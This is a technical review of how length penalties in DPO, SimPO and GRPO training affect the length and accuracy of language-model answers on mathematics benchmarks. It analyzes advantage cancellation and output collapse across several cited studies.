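If later tokens are easier to predict, SimPO's division by length doesn't fully remove the effect of length. Suppose a chosen response has 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.2. A rejected response has 200 tokens that average −0.8, but its first 50 also average −1.2. With β at 2, SimPO scores the rejected response 0.8 higher just because it is longer. After POET cuts it to 50 tokens, the scores are equal.

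Cutting a response short can also make its label wrong. Xiao and colleagues prove that comparing equal-length openings leads to the same ideal model as DPO, but only if the comparison includes the expected value of what comes after the cut. They can't calculate that value in practice, so they keep the original labels. To test this, they had models complete the truncated responses and scored the results with a reward model. The original ranking held in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the dataset.

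The table shows their AlpacaEval 2 results, with lengths in characters. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, so the win rates aren't comparable with those judged by GPT-4.

| Model and objective | Length-controlled win rate | With POET | Raw win rate | With POET | Length | With POET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, DPO | 12.9% | 24.7% | 10.6% | 17.7% | 1,569 | 1,401 |
| Mistral-Base, SimPO | 20.0% | 24.2% | 18.0% | 23.7% | 1,777 | 1,939 |
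| Llama-3-Base, DPO | 16.9% | 28.4% | 14.4% | 21.4% | 1,644 | 1,403 |
| Llama-3-Base, SimPO | 28.0% | 33.8% | 25.3% | 32.3% | 1,777 | 1,964 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, DPO | 65.9% | 70.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% | 1,998 | 1,615 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct, DPO | 78.4% | 79.7% | 76.1% | 72.2% | 2,026 | 1,756 |

POET shortened the answers of every DPO model and lengthened those of both SimPO models by about 10%. This increase would make sense if unequal lengths had been making SimPO's answers too short. But another test suggests that POET's benefit doesn't come from how answers end. Xiao and colleagues halved both responses in each of Mistral-Base's equal-length pairs, which removed their endings, so the loss no longer depended on where either one stopped. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was then 26.1%, higher than with POET alone.

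Truncation alone didn't help SimPO. Cutting each response to half its own length lowered the win rate to 17.0%, and left the two responses in each pair unequal in length.

On Llama-3-Instruct, DPO with POET may have shortened answers too much. They were 19% shorter, and the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose, so the drop on Arena-Hard could come from missing content on difficult requests or from the judge's preference for longer answers.

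POET also requires the better response to be better from early on. When Xiao and colleagues applied it with SimPO to Llama-3-Instruct pairs, the length-controlled win rate fell by 2.8 points with labels from a weak reward model and rose by 2.0 points with labels from a stronger one. They warn against using POET for tasks such as mathematics, where two solutions may differ only in the final answer and truncation could remove that answer.

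The paper's clearest case of short, poor answers comes from a different method, D²PO, which gives each token less weight than the one before. With the recommended setting, tokens after position 200 get less than 2% of the first token's weight. Applying this weighting to SimPO on Mistral-Base shortened answers from 1,777 characters to 1,127. The raw win rate fell from 18.0% to 7.9% and the length-controlled win rate from 20.0% to 12.5%, so the answers probably got worse as well as shorter. Applying it to DPO lengthened answers from 1,569 characters to 1,925 and slightly raised both win rates.

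## Why can a length penalty drive a reasoning model to very short outputs?

GRPO scores each rollout only against the other rollouts for the same problem. When all of them are right, or all are wrong, their rewards may differ only because of length. GRPO then favors the shortest rollout as strongly under a small length penalty as under a large one. A penalty that is too large also shortens outputs, because it makes a quick guess worth more than a worked solution. Several teams have seen outputs collapse and accuracy fall sharply, but their experiments don't always support the causes they propose.

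### How GRPO scores a rollout

GRPO turns the rewards r of a problem's G rollouts into group-relative advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of a rollout's tokens if the rollout's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and two of four rollouts are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the correct rollouts and −1 for the wrong ones. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

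With the simplest length penalty, a rollout of length ℓ and correctness score c earns

$$r = c - \lambda \ell$$

The table shows the advantages in a group with two correct and two wrong rollouts, for different values of λ.

| Rollout | No penalty | λ = 0.01 per 1,000 tokens | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | +1.00 | +1.04 | +1.34 | +1.40 |
| Correct, 8,000 tokens | +1.00 | +0.96 | +0.45 | −0.20 |
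| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.96 | −0.45 | +0.20 |
| Wrong, 6,000 tokens | −1.00 | −1.04 | −1.34 | −1.40 |

In a mixed group like this one, correctness almost entirely determines the advantages when λ is 0.01. Once λ passes about 0.17, the short wrong answer has a higher advantage than the long correct one. At 0.2, the wrong answer's advantage is positive and the correct one's is negative, so training makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

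### When the penalty outweighs the answer

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a penalty of this kind to Llama-3.2-1B, which they had already fine-tuned to write short worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token in either case. Within 50 training steps, GSM8K accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6% and average length from 78.4 tokens to 29.4.

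The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. The bottom row shows a separate version of the model that the team trained to answer without reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 |
| Step 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 |
| Step 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 |
| No reasoning | 21.2% | 0 | about 0.21 |

The average reward rose as accuracy fell, so GRPO was optimizing the reward as specified. The length penalty subtracted 0.39 from the reward for a typical solution, but writing the solution out raised the chance of a correct answer by only 0.33. With any coefficient above about 0.0042, skipping the reasoning would have received a higher average reward than the solutions the model wrote at the start.

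The shortening also went too far on easier problems. On MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 83.9% as solutions shrank from 41.3 tokens to 17.7. The average reward rose from 0.77 to 0.78 by step 30, then fell to 0.75 by step 50. By the end, the model was writing solutions too short to earn the most reward, probably because it had learned brevity on harder problems. Xie and colleagues didn't train a version without the penalty for comparison, but the penalty is the likely cause because the change happened so quickly.

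Their main system used a larger coefficient, 0.01 per token, but applied it only to correct answers. Reinforcement learning raised its GSM8K accuracy from 43.7% to 46.5%, and its reasoning grew from 30.5 to 32.1 tokens. The two runs aren't directly comparable because this system could also replace stretches of text with compressed internal representations.

*Beyond Token Length* (2025) reports similar losses in a different model. GSM8K accuracy was 66.6% at 92 tokens with a penalty on tokens, compared with 89.0% at 344 tokens with a penalty on the number of paragraphs. On MATH-500, accuracy was 64.2% at 598 tokens with the token penalty and 92.0% at 1,353 tokens with the paragraph penalty. The coefficient on length was 0.001. If that applied to each token, 1,000 extra tokens would lower the reward as much as a wrong answer.

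### When every rollout is wrong

A smaller coefficient avoids this trade in mixed groups, but not in groups where every rollout is wrong. Suppose the model fails a hard problem four times, in 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. With λ at 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the rewards are −0.02, −0.04, −0.06 and −0.08. Their mean is −0.05 and their standard deviation is 0.0224, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Multiplying λ by ten multiplies the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation by ten, so the advantages don't change.

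In general, λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{-\lambda \ell_i + \lambda \bar{\ell}}{\lambda\, \mathrm{std}(\ell)} = \frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_i}{\mathrm{std}(\ell)}$$

*LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this result. The derivation ignores the tiny constant that developers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant included, an extremely small λ would lose its effect.

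The length penalty trains the model to make its wrong answers shorter, using four failures that would otherwise have taught it nothing. This training signal is as strong as an ordinary one for correctness. Because GRPO's original loss divides by length, the push per token is larger for the short failure than for the long one. Each token of the 2,000-token failure gets +0.00067, while each token of the 8,000-token failure gets −0.00017.

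This matters more when whole groups fail often. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, calculate that 16 rollouts all fail 2.8% of the time on a problem the model solves one time in five, 19% at one in ten, and 44% at one in twenty. If brevity makes the model less accurate, whole groups fail more often, and training then pushes the model toward shorter outputs more often.

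The advantages don't shrink as the rollouts become similar in length. Four failures of 200, 201, 202 and 203 tokens get the same +1.34 to −1.34 as the four above, so the pressure to shorten is just as strong when there is almost nothing left to cut. Lee and colleagues also argue that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge, but their own formula doesn't support this. With two wrong rollouts of different lengths, the advantages are always +1 and −1, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed 3.9.

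Without the division by the standard deviation, λ would again control how strongly the length penalty affects the advantages. In the example with λ at 0.01, the advantages would range from +0.03 to −0.03. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the division amplifies the differences within any group whose rewards are close together. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, omits the division, but its updates are noisier. Even without the division, short failures would still score slightly better than long ones.

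### Penalizing length only in correct answers

Many developers therefore apply the length term only when the answer is correct. One version gives a bonus for finishing well under the token limit L:

$$r = c + \alpha\, c \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

Every wrong answer now gets a reward of zero, whatever its length. If all four answers in a group are wrong, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero, so the model isn't rewarded for making wrong answers shorter.

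The cancellation still occurs when every rollout is correct. If the four rollouts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens all reach the right answer, their advantages are again +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and α has no effect on them. All-correct groups are common for a capable model. On a problem it solves 97.7% of the time, 69% of groups of 16 rollouts are entirely correct.

Favoring the shortest of several correct solutions does no harm until it makes the model less reliable. Wrong answers then appear in some groups and get strongly negative advantages, which should push the model back toward longer outputs. But if shortening lowers the success rate on an easy problem from 100% to 95%, 44% of groups of 16 will still contain no wrong answers, and all of those groups will train the model to shorten further. Shorter reasoning can also spread from easy problems to hard ones, where every answer in a group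 may be wrong, so the group gives no signal to reason for longer.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested an existing penalty that applies only to correct answers and depends on each answer's length relative to the others in its group. They compared two strengths of this penalty with plain GRPO and with a simple rule that penalizes correct answers only when they exceed 4,000 tokens.

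| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 87.2% | 5,788 | 41.0% | 12,885 |
| Group-based penalty, 0.01 | 76.0% | 1,349 | 41.4% | 9,544 |
| Group-based penalty, 0.2 | 60.5% | 1,265 | 41.3% | 10,412 |
| 4,000-token rule | 86.5% | 1,438 | 32.5% | 3,419 |

Making the penalty 20 times stronger hardly changed the length of the answers on MATH-500, as we would expect if the coefficient often cancels. Accuracy fell only on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, where entirely correct groups should be most common. The 4,000-token rule produced answers of nearly the same average length but lost less than one point of accuracy there, so short answers alone don't explain the drop. The group-based penalty may have cut answers that needed to be long, while the 4,000-token rule gave the model no reason to shorten answers already under that limit.

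Li and colleagues also tried the penalty from Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, which also penalizes wrong answers if they are longer than the midpoint of their group's length range. Training collapsed, and they attribute this to penalizing wrong answers. They give no figures for that run.

### Diluted baselines and mismatched penalties

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, identify two other faults in penalties on correct answers. They consider a reward of 1 − γℓ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If n of the G rollouts are correct, with an average length of L̄, a correct rollout's advantage before the division is

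$$r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r) = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(\ell_i - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar{L}\right)$$

The length term compares the rollout with (n/G)L̄, which is less than the average correct length unless every rollout is correct. Peng and colleagues call this dilution of the length baseline. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, each is 4,000 tokens long, and γ is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. Although the two correct rollouts are equally long, the formula compares both with 2,000 tokens and lowers the advantage of each from 0.5 to 0.4.

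GRPO, however, cancels this dilution when it divides by the standard deviation. The penalty also lowers the standard deviation, from 0.5 to 0.4, so the final advantage is 1, the same as without a penalty. Dilution is a stronger objection to methods that don't divide by the standard deviation.

The other fault is that a fixed γ subtracts more reward when a problem needs a long solution. At 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 0.95 at 1,000 tokens and 0.25 at 15,000. Beyond 20,000 tokens, it scores less than a wrong answer. Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is too large for hard problems and too small for easy ones.

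Their proposed method, DDCA, calculates separate advantages for correctness and length. It compares a correct rollout's length only with those of other correct rollouts, and multiplies the result by the share of the group that is correct:

$$A_i = A_i^{\mathrm{correct}} - \beta\,\frac{n}{G}\left(s_i - \bar{s}_{\mathrm{others}}\right)$$

The score s runs from 0 for a relatively short correct answer to 1 for a relatively long one. On hard problems, where few rollouts are correct, the length term is close to zero. DDCA also doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. With β at 0.2, the shortest of the four correct rollouts above would gain 0.08 from its length instead of 1.34.

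Peng and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, on 2,470 competition problems. They compared DDCA against two other methods: GRPO with a linear length penalty, and RLOO, a similar algorithm, with no penalty. The table gives accuracy and average tokens.

| Benchmark | Start | RLOO, no penalty | GRPO with penalty | DDCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.9%, 1,700 | 87.2%, 1,424 | 77.2%, 224 | 86.9%, 672 |
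| MATH-500 | 90.1%, 3,093 | 89.5%, 2,843 | 89.1%, 2,036 | 88.8%, 2,082 |
| AMC 2023 | 81.7%, 4,993 | 82.3%, 4,468 | 79.4%, 3,226 | 83.2%, 3,515 |
| AIME 2025 | 31.1%, 8,301 | 30.8%, 7,994 | 27.5%, 6,437 | 29.8%, 6,109 |

The linear penalty did the most damage on the easiest benchmark, GSM8K, where it shortened solutions by 87% and lowered accuracy by almost 10 points. AIME solutions got only 22% shorter. This pattern is more consistent with the cancellation in entirely correct groups than with a penalty that is too lenient on easy problems, which would have the opposite effect. GSM8K wasn't in the training data, though, so the brevity must have carried over from the easier competition problems.

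Ablations of DDCA on another model supported the mismatch explanation more than the dilution explanation. Without the scaling by difficulty, AIME accuracy was 21.9% instead of 26.5%. Without the separate comparison among correct rollouts, MATH-500 accuracy was about the same (86.5% against 86.2%) and solutions were longer, at 3,973 tokens against 3,248. If dilution exaggerates the penalty, removing this comparison, which protects against dilution, should have made solutions shorter.

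### Does penalizing wrong answers cause the collapse?

In the broadest comparison, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with 11 different rewards, keeping the data, group size (16 rollouts) and number of training steps (1,200) the same. In their clearest test, they fixed the brevity bonus for correct answers at 0.3 and varied only β, the weight on the length of wrong answers. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens.

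| β | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, run A | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, run B | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even with a weight 30 times smaller than the bonus for correct ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse. They attribute the collapse of run B, which had no such penalty, to over-compression of correct answers. (Short-RL, an earlier method, had also been more stable with a penalty on correct answers only.)

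The evidence for the main cause is weak. If half of all runs collapse without the penalty, as one of two did here, three collapses in a row would happen by chance one time in eight. The paper also gives the term for wrong answers as −β(1 − ℓ/L), which makes a long wrong answer score higher than a short one, whereas the −βℓ in its analysis makes it score lower.

If the runs used the formula as printed, it would have encouraged longer failures. That fits the table, where the final answers in the four collapsed runs got longer as β rose, from 591 tokens to 1,453. But the trend could be a coincidence, since there was only one run at each β above zero, or the formula could be a misprint.

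The results with the other rewards in the comparison don't establish the cause. A plain penalty of 0.3ℓ/L on every answer penalizes long wrong answers more than short ones, and the model trained with it ended at 68.0% on MATH-500 with 561 tokens and solved none of the AIME 2025 problems, down from 30.0%. But the model trained with a reward based on an existing method, GRPO-LEAD, also collapsed, to 55.8% and 1,005 tokens. As the paper defines that reward, every wrong answer earns −1 whatever its length, and every correct answer earns at least 0.37. Neither a reward for brief failure nor too small a gap between right and wrong answers can explain this second collapse, so the most likely cause is the pressure toward shorter answers within groups where every answer is correct.

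Lee and colleagues report collapses in 8 of 8 cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers and in 1 of 6 without one. That makes 14 cases, not 11, and the 8 must include GRPO-LEAD or other rewards whose formulas don't penalize long wrong answers. The control run, which had no length term, kept its accuracy at 88.8% even though its outputs got 26% shorter, so the length terms do seem to cause the collapses, whatever the exact mechanism.

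Their proposed reward, ACOER, applies a brevity bonus only to correct answers:

$$r = 1 + \alpha_t\, \frac{\ln\big(1 + 5(1 - \ell/B_t)\big)}{\ln 6}$$

Wrong answers get no length reward. All the rewards also include a fixed point for correct formatting. The budget B is 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, so it shrinks as those answers get shorter, down to a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight α starts at 0.02 and rises by 2% at each adjustment, but falls by 5% if accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over the last 100 steps.

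After 1,200 steps, the ACOER model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, a 62% reduction. It also matched or beat the original model on three harder benchmarks. But accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of MATH-500's difficulty scale.

It isn't clear that ACOER's adjustable weight prevents collapse. When every answer in a group is correct, α cancels as any other coefficient would, so lowering it helps only in groups with both correct and incorrect answers. The logarithm is also undefined for answers longer than 1.2 times the budget, a limit barely above the average length, so the code must handle those answers in some other way. If it gives them all the same minimum bonus, this would remove some of the pressure to shorten. Lee and colleagues report one ACOER run, and one of the two runs with the fixed bonus also did not collapse.

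### ExpThink's collapse

Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, saw a model collapse even though its reward did not depend on the length of wrong answers. ExpThink records the shortest correct solution the model has found for each problem. A correct answer earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than that record, and a smaller reward, r_pen, otherwise. A wrong answer earns 0. The team tried four values of r_pen on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

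| r_pen | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.0% | 4,636 | 27.9% | 12,019 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% | 7,557 |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% | 5,350 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% | 2,781 |
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% | 1,510 |

With r_pen at 0, average length during training fell from about 7,600 tokens to under 500 within 100 steps. Bian and colleagues explain that wrong answers earned zero, so short failures cost the model nothing and it stopped reasoning. But wrong answers earned zero in all four runs, including the two that improved accuracy on both benchmarks. What changed was the reward for correct answers that were longer than the record. (The runs at 0.3 and 0.7 resumed from earlier checkpoints, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but the runs at 0 and 0.5 both started from the beginning.)

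Suppose the record for a problem is 1,000 tokens, and the model writes correct answers of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens and a wrong one of 400. With r_pen at 0, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the two longer correct answers earn the same reward as the wrong one. ExpThink divides by the number of correct answers instead of the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.25 for the shortest correct answer and −0.08 for each of the other three answers. Because ExpThink's loss weights every token equally and the wrong answer has fewer tokens, training pushes harder against each of the longer correct answers than against the wrong one.

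With r_pen at 0.5, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages are +0.17, 0, 0 and −0.17. The longer correct answers now have an advantage of zero, and only the wrong answer has a negative one.

The problem is worse when no correct answer comes close to the record. If a group has two correct answers, of 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and two wrong ones, an r_pen of 0 gives all four the same reward, so the model learns nothing about which were right. Because the record can only fall, one lucky short solution can keep this happening on a question for the rest of training.

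This complicates the advice to leave wrong answers unpenalized. ExpThink followed that advice in every run, and the model still collapsed when long correct answers earned no more than wrong ones. Lee and colleagues also argue that penalties with a fixed step instead of a continuous slope don't cause collapse. ExpThink's penalty has a step, but the step moves down each time the model finds a shorter solution, so it can keep pushing the model toward shorter outputs.

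The collapse also doesn't show that developers should penalize wrong answers more heavily. GRPO-LEAD's reward, as Lee and colleagues define it, gave every wrong answer −1, and the model trained with it collapsed too. In ExpThink, a larger reward for long correct answers was enough to prevent the collapse without changing the reward for wrong ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation didn't cause a collapse in ExpThink either. When Bian and colleagues restored the division with r_pen at 0.5, the model wrote more. It averaged 1,870 tokens on MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 82.2% to 77.4%, and 8,696 tokens on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 28.8% to 35.4%. The division lets even a small length term act at full strength in some groups, but whether a model collapses also depends on what behavior is rewarded in the other groups.

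## How much accuracy do shortened chains of thought lose, and on which problems?

In most published experiments, a moderate length penalty removes between a fifth and two-thirds of a reasoning model's tokens and lowers its average accuracy by at most about 3 points. Losses are larger than average on competition problems, and strong penalties can lower accuracy by 10 points even on school mathematics.

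### Measured trade-offs

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned ("distilled") on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer of length ℓ earns

$$r = 1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \bar{\ell}}{\mathrm{std}(\ell)}\right)$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the correct rollouts for the same problem. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.80. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. Since α is below 1, even the longest correct answer earns more than a wrong one.

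Arora and Zanette prove that the model that does best under this reward always answers correctly. But they assume that a model can give any response to any prompt with any probability, so the ideal model could write a short correct answer without working it out. Real models need to write out the working to find the answer, so the penalty can still lower their accuracy.

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds no length term to the reward. It cuts off every rollout at a token limit during training, so an answer that comes after the limit gets no reward. In the version reported here, the limit drops from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then to 2,000. Rakotonirina and colleagues instead penalize the share of a correct rollout that comes after the right answer first appears.

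Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, add a bonus to correct answers that shrinks with length:

$$r = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\ell}}$$

With α at 4, cutting a correct answer from 400 tokens to 100 raises its reward from 1.2 to 1.4. Cutting one from 10,000 tokens to 2,500 raises it only from 1.04 to 1.08. The same proportional cut raises the reward five times as much on the easier problem, so the incentive to shorten answers is weaker on hard problems.

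The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the reduction in tokens, both relative to the model before this training. The averages cover four benchmarks for ThinkPrune and seven for Rakotonirina and colleagues.

| Training | Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.1 | Distilled Qwen 7B | −0.9 (50%) | −1.2 (30%) | −4.4 (17%) | – |
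| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.4 | Distilled Qwen 7B | −10.3 (93%) | −10.0 (57%) | −4.4 (25%) | – |
| Hou and colleagues | Distilled Qwen 1.5B | – | +0.3 (65%) | −2.3 (64%) | +0.6 (65%) |
| Hou and colleagues | DeepScaleR 1.5B | – | −1.6 (39%) | −3.8 (44%) | −2.5 (43%) |
| Hou and colleagues | QwQ-32B | – | −1.3 (50%) | −6.3 (45%) | −3.2 (49%) |
| Ling and colleagues, α = 4 | Distilled Qwen 7B | −2.5 (87%) | −1.1 (54%) | +1.0 (29%) | – |
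| Rakotonirina and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | – | – | – | −2.6 (22%) |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | – | – | – | −1.2 (29%) |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | – | – | – | −2.6 (40%) |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | Distilled Qwen 7B | – | – | – | +0.4 (26%) |

(The abstract of the Amazon paper gives losses of 1.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.5 for Qwen3-32B, but its detailed results work out to 1.2 and 2.6.)

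The accuracy losses Hou and colleagues report are moderate partly because of how they selected their models. From each training run, they kept the checkpoint that produced the shortest reasoning while losing no more than a tenth of the original accuracy on the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems. The three models in the table lost 8 to 9% of their original accuracy on AIME 2024, close to that limit. A stricter limit would probably have led to smaller losses and longer reasoning.

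Before-and-after figures like these can also hide accuracy lost to the length penalty. Arora and Zanette trained a control without the penalty (α = 0), and the 1.5B model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.8%. With α at 0.2, it reached 79.5%, which is 3.2 points better than before training but 6.3 points worse than the control. Ling and colleagues report a rise from 76.5% to 86.3% for the same model with 43% fewer tokens, but they give no results for an unpenalized run, so their penalty's effect on accuracy is unknown.

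### Hard problems have less to spare

Under mild penalties, models tend to lose more accuracy on hard problems, even when they shorten those solutions less. With the penalty coefficient α at 0.1, Arora and Zanette's 7B model halved the length of its GSM8K solutions and lost 0.9 points of accuracy, but it lost 4.4 points on AIME 2024 after shortening its solutions by only 17%. QwQ-32B shortened its solutions to MATH-500 and AIME by similar proportions, but lost about five times as much accuracy on AIME as on MATH-500. Rakotonirina and colleagues halved the length of Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 solutions without lowering its accuracy. On AIME 2025, its accuracy fell by 6 points, which alone lowered its average across seven benchmarks by 0.9 points and accounts for most of the drop in that average.

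Some of this pattern could be noise. Arora and Zanette drew ten samples for each of the 30 AIME problems, and the 7B model's accuracy didn't fall steadily as the penalty grew. It was 56.0% with α at 0.05, 51.3% at 0.1, 53.3% at 0.2 and 51.3% at 0.4. The ThinkPrune results use 16 samples per problem for QwQ-32B and 64 for the smaller models, so sampling noise is less likely to explain them.

Hard problems would be more vulnerable to shortening because a model can cut a smaller share of its reasoning on them before losing steps it needs. Suppose it writes 1,600 tokens on an easy problem that needs 200, and 13,000 on a hard one that needs 9,000. It can drop 87% of its reasoning on the first but only 31% on the second. Halving both still leaves more than enough tokens for the easy problem, but the hard one ends up 2,500 short.

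Accuracy also depends on which parts of the reasoning the model cuts. In an example from Hou and colleagues, a woman walks four miles every third day, and the problem is to find the fewest miles she could walk in February. With a budget of 2,000 thinking tokens, the original model used 453 on understanding the question and 991 on checking its work, then gave the wrong answer, 40. After ThinkPrune training, the model used 166 tokens on understanding the question, accounted for the fact that she could start later in the month, and reached the correct answer of 36 in about 1,400 tokens. Most of the tokens removed had gone to restating and rechecking, so this solution got shorter without losing a necessary step.

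The steepest loss on hard problems came from a baseline without reinforcement learning, in which Arora and Zanette fine-tuned the 7B model on its own shortest correct solutions. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on GSM8K, 15.1 on MATH-500 and 35.7 on AIME (from 55.7% to 20.0%), even though the reduction in tokens was smallest on AIME (57%). Cutting off the original model at 8,000 tokens gave 41.0% on AIME, with responses only 20% longer on average than the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model therefore lost much more accuracy than a tight token budget explains. One possible reason is that the training set left out every problem the model had failed, so the model learned brevity mainly on problems that were easy for it.

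Strong penalties can reverse the pattern. At an α of 0.4, the 7B model lost about 10 points on both GSM8K and MATH-500 but only 4.4 on AIME. Its GSM8K solutions shrank from 1,626 tokens to 106, while its AIME solutions became only a quarter shorter. Arora and Zanette's reward scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, so, as with GRPO, it still favors shorter answers after the unnecessary tokens are gone.

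### Is there a length below which accuracy collapses?

Ling and colleagues think accuracy falls sharply once answers become shorter than the model needs to solve the problem, and that this minimum length depends on the model's ability. In their account, subtracting a strong length penalty from the reward for correct answers leaves long correct answers with little more reward than wrong ones, so training makes long correct answers rarer. Their own reward avoids this small gap by giving any correct answer at least 1 more than a wrong one.

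Accuracy still fell sharply when the bonus was large enough. The table gives the distilled 7B model's accuracy and average token count at each setting, averaged over three training runs.

| α | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6%, 1,629 | 92.4%, 4,141 | 54.7%, 12,816 |
| 1 | 91.6%, 429 | 91.2%, 2,015 | 55.0%, 9,301 |
| 5 | 91.7%, 291 | 89.0%, 2,009 | 54.0%, 8,458 |
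| 8 | 91.9%, 139 | 88.5%, 1,362 | 50.7%, 9,618 |
| 10 | 87.6%, 133 | 78.9%, 816 | 42.3%, 7,242 |

Rewarding every correct answer more than any wrong one doesn't protect accuracy, because a model can make up for the reward it loses on wrong answers by keeping its correct ones short. With α at 10, a correct answer gets a reward of 2 at 100 tokens and 3 at 25, while a wrong answer gets 0. A model that is right two-thirds of the time in 25 tokens therefore gets the same average reward as one that is always right in 100.

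The MATH-500 results fit the idea of a threshold. Accuracy fell by less than 4 points as solutions shrank by two-thirds, then by almost 10 more points when they shrank further to 816 tokens. Other results fit less well. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 4.3 points when solutions shortened by only six tokens. When Ling and colleagues raised α from 20 to 30 for the 1.5B model, its AIME accuracy dropped from 28.3% to 21.7%, although its outputs got slightly longer. Average length alone can't explain these two drops. *DLER* (2025) argues that the trade-off depends more on the optimization algorithm than on the penalty's design.

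The original model wrote a thinking section for every problem on all three benchmarks. The trained model wrote one in 26 of 1,319 GSM8K responses, 162 of 500 MATH-500 responses and all 30 AIME responses. Ling and colleagues count this as a success because the model had learned to skip deliberation on easy problems.

The model can still reason when it omits the thinking section. In one example, it adds two people's earnings and subtracts the total from their goal in 54 tokens, whereas the original model did the same calculations twice in 265. Omitting the section also can't explain the accuracy lost on the hardest problems, because the model included it in every response to them. It could have lowered accuracy on MATH-500, where two-thirds of the responses had no thinking section and some of the problems are difficult. Ling and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for responses with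 and without one, so it's unclear whether the model skipped it on problems where it would have helped.

### Do small models lose more?

The same length penalty lowered accuracy more in the smaller of Arora and Zanette's models. With α set to 0.4, the 1.5B model lost 16.9 points on GSM8K, 12.3 on MATH-500 and 3.4 on AIME compared with controls trained without a penalty, while the 7B model lost 11.3, 9.4 and 2.4. The two models shortened their solutions by similar amounts, about 90% on GSM8K and about half on MATH-500.

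Rakotonirina and colleagues found a similar pattern. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B each lost 2.6 points on average, but the larger model saved 40% of its tokens and the smaller one 22%. A less capable model makes more mistakes while reasoning, so it plausibly benefits more from checking its work. Ling and colleagues similarly suggest that the 7B model saved more on GSM8K because those problems are too simple for it to need long reasoning.

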